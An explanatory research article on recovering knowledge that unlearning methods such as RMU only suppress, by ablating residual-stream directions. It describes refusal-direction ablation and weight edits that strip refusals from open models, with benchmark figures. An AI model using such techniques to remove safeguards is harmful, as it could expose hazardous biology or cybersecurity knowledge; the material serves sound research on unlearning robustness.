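# Ablating suppression directions to undo language model unlearning

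## What unlearning is meant to do and how it is tested

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer uses, chosen knowledge. The field grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers asked how a company could do this after training a model on the data. The aims widened with large language models, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the shift from privacy towards copyright and safety. In safety work, the target is usually a whole field of dangerous knowledge, such as the biology of enhanced pathogens. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get past the refusals, and a model without the knowledge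 could not provide it even then.

Researchers disagree about whether unlearned models lack the knowledge they were meant to forget. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, took a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and deleted certain directions from its internal activations while it ran. The model regained the accuracy it had lost without further training. This suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights and that unlearning had only kept the model from using it.

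### The forget set, the retain set and the ideal of retraining

The formal definition of unlearning starts from data. Let $D$ be the data on which a developer trained the original model. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ whose influence should disappear, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is everything else. The ideal unlearned model is the one the developer would have obtained by training on $R$ alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the exact version as

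$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R), \qquad \Theta_R \sim \mathrm{Train}(R),$$

where $\Theta_D$ is the original model and $\mathcal{L}$ stands for a probability distribution over models. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so that two runs on the same data end in different weights. A looser version asks only that the distance between the two distributions stay below some tolerance, and researchers may measure that distance on the weights or on the model's behaviour.

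Retraining a large model for every unlearning request costs too much, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that for language models the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for comparison. Retraining without the unwanted data also may not stop a model from producing similar content. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model that draws something very like him, because models generalise beyond their training examples.

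Practical methods therefore start from the original model and adjust its weights $\theta$ to make a sum of two terms small. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; F) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R).$$

The forget term penalises the model for behaving on the forget set as it used to, the retain term penalises it for changing its behaviour on other inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Two methods appear often in work on ablation. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains the model's activations on forget texts towards one fixed random vector. NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) is a more stable form of gradient ascent that lowers the probability of forget-set answers.

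Nobody can list the exact training documents that taught a model hazardous knowledge, so the forget set is a sample of texts on the topic. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected biology papers from the database PubMed and passages on offensive security from the code-hosting site GitHub. They also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but chose general Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the retain texts were quite unlike the forget texts. Similar texts risked teaching the hazardous knowledge back to the model.

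That choice matters because a training method has no other information about where the dangerous topic ends. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect defines what the model forgets. They distinguish under-forgetting, where the model can still produce the knowledge when a question is paraphrased or indirect, from over-forgetting, where the model also loses unrelated knowledge.

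Yoon and colleagues would not call this kind of work unlearning, because it has no precisely specified $F$ and no retrained model to compare with, only a policy about what the model should not be able to answer. They would prefer words such as "suppression" or "editing". Their objection is valid with respect to guarantees, but safety researchers still use "unlearning" in the wide sense.

### Removed or suppressed

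Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, and after the procedure the model answers "Lyon" when asked for the capital. A user can't tell from that answer alone whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed. If it was removed, nothing in the weights connects France with Paris any longer, and only teaching the model the fact again would bring it back. If it was suppressed, the weights still connect France with Paris, but some other change keeps the connection from affecting the output, and cancelling that change would make the model answer "Paris" again.

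In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether their designers intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. They class gradient ascent (which runs the ordinary training objective backwards on the forget set) and NPO as removal-intended, and RMU as suppression-intended. However, the survey also reviews findings that methods designed to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it. In work on ablation, "suppression" means that knowledge is present in the weights but not used. Bogen and colleagues instead use the word for keeping content out of a system's outputs, which includes filters that leave the model unchanged.

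Some of the clearest evidence that the distinction between removal and suppression matters comes from outside language models. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, to find the features of the class that was meant to be forgotten, and then steered the activations with those features while the classifier ran. For most of the methods, the classifier largely regained its ability to recognize the class. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied a much simpler model, in which every contribution to the output is known, and found mixed results. Changing a single constant in the output could recover a suppressed feature in some conditions but not in others. Training the model on its other outputs could also weaken the feature's internal representation, even when no part of the training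 targeted it. Removal and suppression may therefore be two ends of a scale, with many unlearned models somewhere between.

### The residual stream

How a change in one place can block knowledge stored in another depends on the way a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, passes information along. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding $x_0$, a list of numbers looked up in a table. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it:

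$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell).$$

After $L$ layers, the vector is the embedding plus everything the layers have added. A final matrix turns this vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probability that each token comes next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer as "reading" from the residual stream by a linear projection and "writing" to it by addition. Each attention layer moves information between tokens' vectors, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) that follows processes each token's vector separately. The stream computes nothing, and the layers communicate only through it. Its vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can keep different information in different subspaces. Whatever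 a layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

In a simple case of suppression, the Paris training might teach an early layer to add a large vector to the stream whenever the text concerns France. The later layers all read this vector, and it may keep them from producing "Paris" even though their own weights, which store the association, are unchanged. The whole effect of unlearning would then come from one added term along a single direction, and in principle someone could subtract it.

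### WMDP and MMLU

Most experiments on hazardous knowledge measure it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing questions about hazardous knowledge would be dangerous, so the WMDP questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. To check whether the questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public biology set, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry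 knowledge because they doubted that the benefit outweighed the loss of general ability, and later research has mostly used the biology and cybersecurity questions.

Each question has four options. The evaluation software gives the model the question and options, then compares the logits of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The letter with the highest logit, and so the highest probability of the four, counts as the model's answer. A multiple-choice score is a narrow measure of what a model knows, but the model doesn't have to write anything, so even one that would refuse in conversation gets a score. Łucki and colleagues choose this scoring because it can detect knowledge behind a refusal. Guessing gives 25% on average. On the 1,273 biology questions, guessing would usually score within about two and a half points of that figure, so a score of 31% is close to chance but probably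 above it.

A low WMDP score is not enough to show successful unlearning, because a developer could get one by wrecking the model. Papers therefore report accuracy on MMLU beside it. This benchmark, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5% on it, and the paper estimates expert accuracy at about 90%. Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters (accuracy in per cent):

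| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 44.0 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 57.1 | 28.2 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 40.7 | 35.0 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 51.2 | 39.3 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 44.7 | 39.5 |

SSD lowered the biology score by 13.5 points but MMLU by 17.4, which looks like general damage. RMU lowered biology by 32.5 points and MMLU by only one. But MMLU averages 57 subjects, so a small overall drop can include large drops in a few of them. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, about the level of guessing, and from 65% to 45% on computer security, while it fell only five points on college biology. Virology and computer security are ordinary academic subjects close to the forget set, and the losses there are over-forgetting in Peleg and colleagues' sense.

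### The recovery share

Experiments that try to undo unlearning start from models with different scores, so raw accuracies are awkward to compare. The recovery share puts them on one scale. It is the accuracy that an intervention regains divided by the accuracy that unlearning took away:

$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{A_{\text{after intervention}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

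In a hypothetical example, the original model scores 65% on the biology questions and the unlearned model scores 30%, a loss of 35 points. Ablating a direction then raises the score to 58%, a gain of 28 points. The recovery share is 28/35, or 80%. A share of zero means the intervention regained nothing, and the share can exceed 100% if the model ends up slightly better than the original.

The share becomes unreliable when unlearning lowered the score only a little. If the loss was 35 points, a random change of two points in the final score moves the share by about 6 percentage points. If the loss was 16 points, roughly what RMU caused on the cybersecurity questions, the same change moves the share by 12.5 percentage points. Łucki and colleagues therefore report their main results on biology and treat the cybersecurity scores as more volatile.

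### White-box access

Deleting a direction from a model's activations requires access to those activations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where an outsider can only send queries and observe the outputs, from white-box access, where the outsider can also inspect the weights, activations and gradients and fine-tune the model. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for the black-box case, in which a company would unlearn the hazardous knowledge and then serve the model through an interface that returns only tokens and logits.

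Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. They can edit its weights, change its activations during a run or train it further, and no provider can reapply unlearning to their copy. Li and colleagues tested one such case by fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget texts. Its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered, and they concluded that RMU does not mitigate the risk from open models.

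That experiment is weak evidence about whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only suppressed it, since the texts could have taught it to the model again. Łucki and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. They consider unlearning for safety to have failed if someone can recover substantial accuracy without updating the weights, or by training on data with little or no connection to the forgotten knowledge. They assume white-box access to the unlearned model and, for some methods, a copy of the original model.

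White-box tests can also fail to find the supposedly unlearned knowledge. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a model's activations, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. Elsewhere in the paper they are less sure, and allow that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it. The probe result is compatible with both readings. Probes use activations that the unlearned layers have already disturbed, so they would miss facts that remain in the weights of later layers if the disturbed activations no longer trigger their retrieval.

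## What it means to ablate a direction

To ablate a direction is to remove, from every residual-stream vector, the part that lies along it. Let $x$ be the vector for one token at one point in the model, and let $r$ be the direction, a vector of length one. The dot product $r \cdot x$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Because $r$ has length one, this number measures how far $x$ extends along $r$. Ablation subtracts exactly that much of $r$:

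$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x).$$

Afterwards $r \cdot x' = 0$, and everything at right angles to $r$ stays as it was.

Three dimensions are enough to show how this could undo unlearning. Suppose the original model's activation on a forget text is $(1, 2, 0)$, and unlearning has taught an early layer to add 10 on the third axis. The unlearned model then has $(1, 2, 10)$. The direction is $r = (0, 0, 1)$, the dot product is 10, and

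$$x' = (1, 2, 10) - 10\,(0, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 0).$$

The later layers now receive the same vector as in the original model, and if unlearning didn't change their weights, they compute the same answer. The calculation requires only the direction of the added vector, not its size.

In a real model, $r$ is not known in advance, so researchers have to estimate it, usually with a method from work on refusal.

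### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal cause of refusals in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group and took the difference in means:

$$r \propto \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}},$$

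which they scaled to length one before ablating it. Averaging cancels most of what varies from one prompt to the next within a group, and the subtraction cancels what the two groups share. The result is whatever differs consistently between them.

A difference-in-means direction may represent more than one thing. Harmful and harmless prompts differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues concede that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger" and that they call it a refusal direction only because of its effect. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later separated the two, finding a harmfulness direction at the instruction itself and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. They also found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the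 request as harmful. Similarly, in an unlearned model, the difference in means between biology texts and other texts may contain the subject of biology as well as anything that unlearning added.

Activations also differ between layers and tokens, so the method yields many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues computed one for every layer at each of the template tokens that chat software places after the user's instruction, which gives 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens. They compared the candidates on separate validation prompts, keeping only those that caused refusals of harmless requests when added and barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts when ablated. From these, they chose the one whose ablation reduced refusal most. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the words that usually begin a refusal.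 An edited Llama-3 8B model could still write a refusal sentence when they asked it to repeat one, which suggests that the method found something more general than those words.

The main test used 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench, with ablation at every layer and every token. On Llama-3 8B, ablation reduced the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. The second measure matters because gibberish contains no refusal phrases either. When the researchers instead added the difference in means to the activations at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous.

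The method worked less well on some models. Three edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. An edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. The prompt contains explicit safety rules, yet giving the same rules to Qwen 7B lowered its rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Evidently, something other than the ablated direction could still produce refusals in Llama-2.

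The models mostly kept their general ability. MMLU accuracy changed by less than one point in 11 of the 13 models, and the largest drop was two points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics that models learn to refuse.

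Later tests found larger side effects. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared public tools for removing refusal and found that the change in accuracy on grade-school mathematics ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tried the method on four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ablation typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%. It also made them comply with more harmful requests, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, possibly because the decision to refuse is no longer made at a single point. Whether a model refused varied much less when the researchers fixed its chain of thought, so part of the decision took place during the reasoning.

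Refusal is an easier case than unlearning in one respect, because a refusing model clearly still has the knowledge. Ablating its refusal direction only has to change whether the model outputs that knowledge. An unlearned model may no longer have the knowledge, and whether removing refusal would help recover any of it is a separate question.

### Editing the weights instead

Ablating activations requires software that intercepts the model at every layer while it runs. Arditi and colleagues show that a single edit of the weights has the same effect. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream. It turns some internal vector $t$ of its component into an output $Wt$, which the model adds to the stream. The output is always a weighted sum of the columns of $W$, so it is enough to ablate $r$ from each column:

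$$W' = W - r\,(r^\top W).$$

For any $t$, $W't$ has no part along $r$. The same edit applies to a bias, a constant vector that some components add to their output: $b' = b - r\,(r \cdot b)$. In a transformer, the matrices to edit are the token embedding, the positional embedding if there is one, and the output matrices of the attention layers and MLPs.

To see that the two forms agree, start with the embedding. Ablating $r$ from a token's embedding gives the same vector as looking it up in an edited table, so both versions of the model begin with the same $x$, and $r \cdot x = 0$. The next component reads this $x$. Its reading weights are the same in both versions, so it computes the same $t$. In the version with ablated activations, the model adds $Wt + b$ and then projects out $r$:

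$$(x + Wt + b) - r\,\bigl(r \cdot (x + Wt + b)\bigr) = x - r\,(r \cdot x) + W't + b' = x + W't + b'.$$

The term $r\,(r \cdot x)$ is zero because $x$ has no part along $r$. The right-hand side is what the model with edited weights computes. It also has no part along $r$, so the same argument applies to each later component through the last layer.

The proof depends on editing everything that writes to the stream. Suppose someone edits the attention and MLP outputs but leaves the embedding $x_0$ as it was. No layer can then add or remove anything along $r$, and every later vector satisfies

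$$r \cdot x_\ell = r \cdot x_0.$$

The part along $r$ stays at its initial value, which is not zero. Some later methods leave this part in place. For example, *WRDO* (Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues, 2026) edits only the attention and MLP output matrices. Such an edit may still work well if the embeddings contain little of $r$, but its results can differ from those of full ablation. The proof also assumes that a component's output goes straight into the stream. If a model first rescales the output entry by entry, this can bring back a part along $r$.

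Editing the weights produces an ordinary model that anyone can run without special software. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal this way from a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than five dollars in computing.

### Restoring the mean instead of zero

In the example above, the original model had nothing on the third axis, so setting it to zero did no harm. Suppose instead that the original activation was $(1, 2, 0.5)$. Unlearning adds 10 to the third axis, giving $(1, 2, 10.5)$. The dot product is now 10.5, and ablation gives $(1, 2, 0)$, deleting the original 0.5 along with the added 10. If the original model used that axis, ablation removes that information on every input, including inputs unrelated to the forget set.

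Subtracting a fixed vector would avoid this on the forget text, since $10.5 - 10 = 0.5$. But subtracting the same vector on a text where unlearning had added nothing would give $(1, 2, -9.5)$, which may be far from anything the later layers normally receive. Arditi and colleagues saw this effect with refusal, where subtracting the difference in means suppressed refusal about as well as ablation did but raised the prediction error on ordinary text more. On Llama-3 8B, the error rose from 2.348 to 2.469 with subtraction and to only 2.362 with ablation. Subtraction moves the activations towards normal values on harmful prompts but away from them on harmless prompts.

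Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, propose a correction. They argue that zero has no special claim to be the value at which a behaviour is absent, because typical activations often lie far from it. A better default is the average on texts where the behaviour does not occur. If $\mu$ is that average activation, the corrected operation is

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x) + r\,(r \cdot \mu).$$

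It removes the part along $r$ and puts back the normal amount. The name "affine" refers to the added constant, since an affine function is a linear function plus a constant. If the normal mean on the third axis is 0.4, the operations compare as follows:

| | Forget text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | (1, 2, 0.5) | (1, 2, 0.5) |
| Unlearned model | (1, 2, 10.5) | (1, 2, 0.5) |
| Subtraction of 10 | (1, 2, 0.5) | (1, 2, −9.5) |
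| Ablation | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Affine correction | (1, 2, 0.4) | (1, 2, 0.4) |

The correction reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1 but can't remove it, because every token gets the same value on the third axis. Any information the original model kept in the variation around the mean is still lost.

The correction matters more the further the mean lies from zero. Marshall and colleagues tested it on the refusal behaviour of ten open models. In an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain ablation turned the output into strings of digits and fragments, while the affine version gave coherent text. Arditi and colleagues found no such collapse in their 13 transformers, so zero was apparently close enough to the normal value in those models. An unlearned model's accuracy may stay low after ablation because zero is too far from the normal value, so a failure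 to restore accuracy doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is gone.

### Several directions

Unlearning may add more than one vector. To ablate $k$ directions at once, a researcher needs unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that are all at right angles to one another, which mathematicians call orthonormal. The formula is then

$$x' = x - \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\,(q_i \cdot x),$$

or $x' = x - QQ^\top x$ if $Q$ is the matrix with the $q_i$ as its columns. The weight edit becomes $W' = W - QQ^\top W$, and the proof of equivalence goes through as before.

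Estimated directions usually overlap, and using them without preparation gives wrong results. Take $(1, 2, 10)$ again, with the directions $r_1 = (0, 0, 1)$ and $r_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The dot products are 10 and 9.2. Subtracting both parts gives

$$(1, 2, 10) - (0, 0, 10) - (0, 5.52, 7.36) = (1, -3.52, -7.36),$$

which still has a large part on the third axis, now with the opposite sign, because the sum subtracts the overlap twice. Ablating $r_1$ first and $r_2$ afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. It gives $(1, 1.28, -0.96)$, since removing $r_2$ puts something back on the third axis.

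The Gram–Schmidt procedure fixes this. It keeps $r_1$, subtracts from $r_2$ the part that lies along $r_1$, and rescales the remainder to length one. Here the remainder is $(0, 0.6, 0)$, which becomes $(0, 1, 0)$. Ablating the two orthonormal directions gives $(1, 0, 0)$. This vector has no component along either original direction, but it has also lost the 2 on the second axis, which came from the original model. Each additional direction can remove more of the suppression, but also more of the information the model uses.

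### Random directions as a control

Accuracy might rise after ablation even if the direction was not special, because any interference with an unlearned model might disturb whatever keeps its score low. Choosing the best of many candidate directions can also produce a high score by luck. If a researcher tried 160 directions and every ablated model only guessed at the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, the best of them would still score about 28%, three points above chance. Experimenters therefore repeat the ablation with an equal number of random directions and compare the results. The random directions should go through the same selection, and the final score should come from questions that were not used for selection.

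A random direction is a fairly weak control, though. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the activation's length, so ablating it changes almost nothing. In the example with $(1, 2, 10)$, the component along the third axis is about 98% of the length. If ablating the third axis restores accuracy and ablating a random direction doesn't, then deleting an arbitrary direction isn't enough, but deleting another equally large component might be. A stricter control would use a direction along which the activation has a similarly large component, such as one where activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

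### One refusal direction or several

The title of the 2024 paper claims that a single direction mediates refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They trained a direction by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They aimed for a direction that, when ablated, makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones and, when added, makes the model refuse harmless requests. Ablating the trained directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating difference-in-means directions, and lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average.

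They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone is the set of all combinations of several orthonormal vectors with non-negative weights, and they wanted every direction inside it to control refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In the smaller Qwen models, many directions sampled from the larger cones worked poorly. The larger models, which have wider residual streams, supported cones of higher dimension.

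Orthogonal directions can still depend on each other. If $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal, ablating $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves $r \cdot x$ unchanged at that point in the network. But later layers compute non-linear functions of their input, so without $v$ they may write less of $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in a small Gemma model, where ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore imposed a stricter condition, that ablating one direction must not change how strongly the other appears in any layer. Several directions met this condition and still suppressed refusal much more than random vectors did, although each additional direction was weaker than the previous ones. In the Gemma model, ablating these directions together suppressed refusal more with each one added, and ablating four of them outperformed ablating the difference in means. Combining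 differences in means from several layers did not produce a similar gain.

This is good evidence that one direction is not the whole mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the mechanisms are distinct, because the researchers trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated by ablating the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge this limitation.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated 11 refusal directions in each of three models, some from harmful requests and others from requests that were incomplete, impossible for a language model or wrongly refused. The directions differed considerably. On Gemma 2, a typical pair had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet adding any of them had almost the same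 effect, making the model refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this was because the directions shared a core of common features and differed in a number of more specialised ones.

Ablation gave a less uniform result. Directions from a single category often failed on a shared pool of prompts, while one direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories worked on most of them. The figures are the percentage of previously refused prompts that the model no longer refused:

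| Model | Directions from one category | Direction from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9 to 73.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1 to 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 to 14.1 | 81.1 |

A single direction can remove most refusals if it is estimated from varied enough prompts. Joad and colleagues used only 32 prompts per group for each estimate, so noise may explain some of the failures. But when an ablation has no effect, the direction may also have come from too narrow a sample of prompts. This applies to unlearned models as much as to refusal.

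Ablating any one direction in a refusal cone is enough to suppress refusal, but this may not carry over to unlearning, which could use redundant directions. If unlearning added 10 on each of two axes, and either addition alone kept the later layers from producing the answer, then ablating one axis would restore nothing, and it would take ablating both to reveal that the knowledge was still there.

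## Why RMU leaves a direction that can be ablated

The number of directions that must be ablated depends on the unlearning objective. RMU trains the model to move its activations on every forget text towards one fixed vector. The easiest way to do this is to add nearly the same vector to all of them, and ablating a single direction can remove that vector.

### The two losses

Before training, Li and colleagues draw a vector with random entries between 0 and 1 and scale it to length one. This vector, $u$, stays fixed throughout training. Let $h_t$ be the residual-stream vector for token $t$ after a chosen layer $\ell$, and let $h_t^0$ be the same vector in the original model. For a text of $n$ tokens, the forget loss is

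$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert h_t - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

averaged over the forget set. It is zero only if every token's vector equals $c\,u$, where the number $c$ sets the length of the target. The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the original activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert h_t - h_t^0 \rVert^2.$$

This is averaged over the retain set, and training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, the procedure alternates between updates on each.

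Both losses depend only on the activations at layer $\ell$. Training changes the MLPs in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ and leaves all other weights alone. Li and colleagues searched for good settings for each model and chose these:

| | Layer $\ell$ | $c$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |

Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31, and RMU changes only layers 5, 6 and 7. The 24 layers after them have the same weights as in the original model, so any facts stored there remain after unlearning.

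The direction of $u$ has no meaning. An earlier version, CUT, steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked because it lengthened the activations, and that a random vector of the same length worked equally well. When they applied RMU to Yi-34B, the activations on forget texts became much longer after about 200 updates, while those on harmless biology and computing texts, which were not part of the training, stayed roughly the same length.

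A long added vector disrupts the later layers because each layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it. In the earlier example, the vector was $(1, 2, 0)$ in the original model and $(1, 2, 10)$ after unlearning. Rescaled to length one, these become about $(0.45, 0.89, 0)$ and $(0.10, 0.20, 0.98)$. The original content is still there, but the later layers receive it at about a fifth of its former strength, along with a large component that is not useful to them.

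In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that activation length affects whether RMU works. They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31, always with $c = 6.5$. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activations on forget texts started out shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them towards that value. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length hardly changed during training, and the forget loss did not converge.

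### Why one target leads to one offset

Let $\mu$ be the average of the original activations over all forget tokens. At the start of training, the average forget loss is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{average of } \lVert h_t - c\,u\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert \mu - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \text{average of } \lVert h_t - \mu\rVert^2.$$

The term with $\mu - c\,u$ measures how far the average activation is from the target. The term with $h_t - \mu$, the spread, measures how much activations differ between tokens. The later layers use these differences to process one text differently from another.

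Adding the single vector $c\,u - \mu$ to the activation of every forget token moves the average exactly to the target without changing the spread. Suppose $c = 6.5$, $\mu$ has length 2 and is at right angles to $u$, and the spread is 5. Adding the vector then removes the distance term, $6.5^2 + 2^2 = 46.25$, which is 90% of the loss. With $c = 300$, it would remove more than 99.9%. To reduce the spread as well, the trained layers would have to subtract whatever distinguishes each token from the others, which is a different vector for each token.

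Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, also tends to find the offset. An MLP consists of many neurons. A neuron's input weights determine how strongly it fires on a token, and its output weights determine which vector it then adds to the stream. If neuron $j$ fires with strength $a_{jt}$ on token $t$ and has output weights $w_j$, it adds $a_{jt}\,w_j$. In layer $\ell$, one step of plain gradient descent on the forget loss at that token changes this contribution by an amount proportional to

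$$a_{jt}^2\,(c\,u - h_t).$$

The $c\,u$ terms all point the same way, so they add up over many tokens, while the $h_t$ terms point in different directions and partly cancel. Every neuron that fires on forget texts therefore shifts towards writing roughly the same vector.

The retain loss limits which neurons can change. If a neuron also fires on Wikipedia articles, changing its output adds the offset to those articles too, and in Zephyr-7B the training objective multiplies that error by 1,200. Changing neurons that already fire on hazardous biology or cybersecurity and rarely on general text raises the retain loss least. After training, these neurons add a large vector along $u$ when the hazardous subject comes up and little otherwise.

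### What would happen if the forget loss reached zero

The offset only lowers the forget loss part of the way. If the loss reached zero on some text, every token of that text would have $h_t = c\,u$ at layer $\ell$. Ablating $u$ there would give

$$c\,u - u\,(u \cdot c\,u) = c\,u - c\,u = 0.$$

Every token would then carry the zero vector, regardless of the text. The later layers receive information about the text only through these vectors, so they would compute the same output for every question, and accuracy would stay at chance. The facts would still be in the weights of the later layers, but ablation could not recover them.

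In practice, ablation restores much of the lost accuracy, so the activations of real RMU models must contain more than $c\,u$. Training apparently stops well before the forget loss reaches zero, at least on texts like the benchmark questions, which are not part of the forget set. This argument is exact only for ablation at layer $\ell$, but experimenters usually ablate at every layer. That also changes the inputs of the trained layers, and in principle it could stop them from cancelling the original content. However, a model that had learned only the offset would show the same recovery, and the forget loss strongly pushes training toward learning the offset first.

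Dang and colleagues assume something close to the limit in their theoretical analysis. They write the activation of each forget token as $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error, and derive that the unlearned model's logits become more random. If $\epsilon$ were pure noise, ablating $u$ would leave only that noise. To support their account, they measure the cosine similarity between $u$ and the activations on forget texts, and find that it rises with $c$ until most values are close to 1.

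A cosine close to 1 is weak evidence that the remainder is noise, however. Take an activation of length 1 at right angles to $u$, leave it completely intact and add $6.5\,u$. The cosine with $u$ is

$$\frac{6.5}{\sqrt{6.5^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.99.$$

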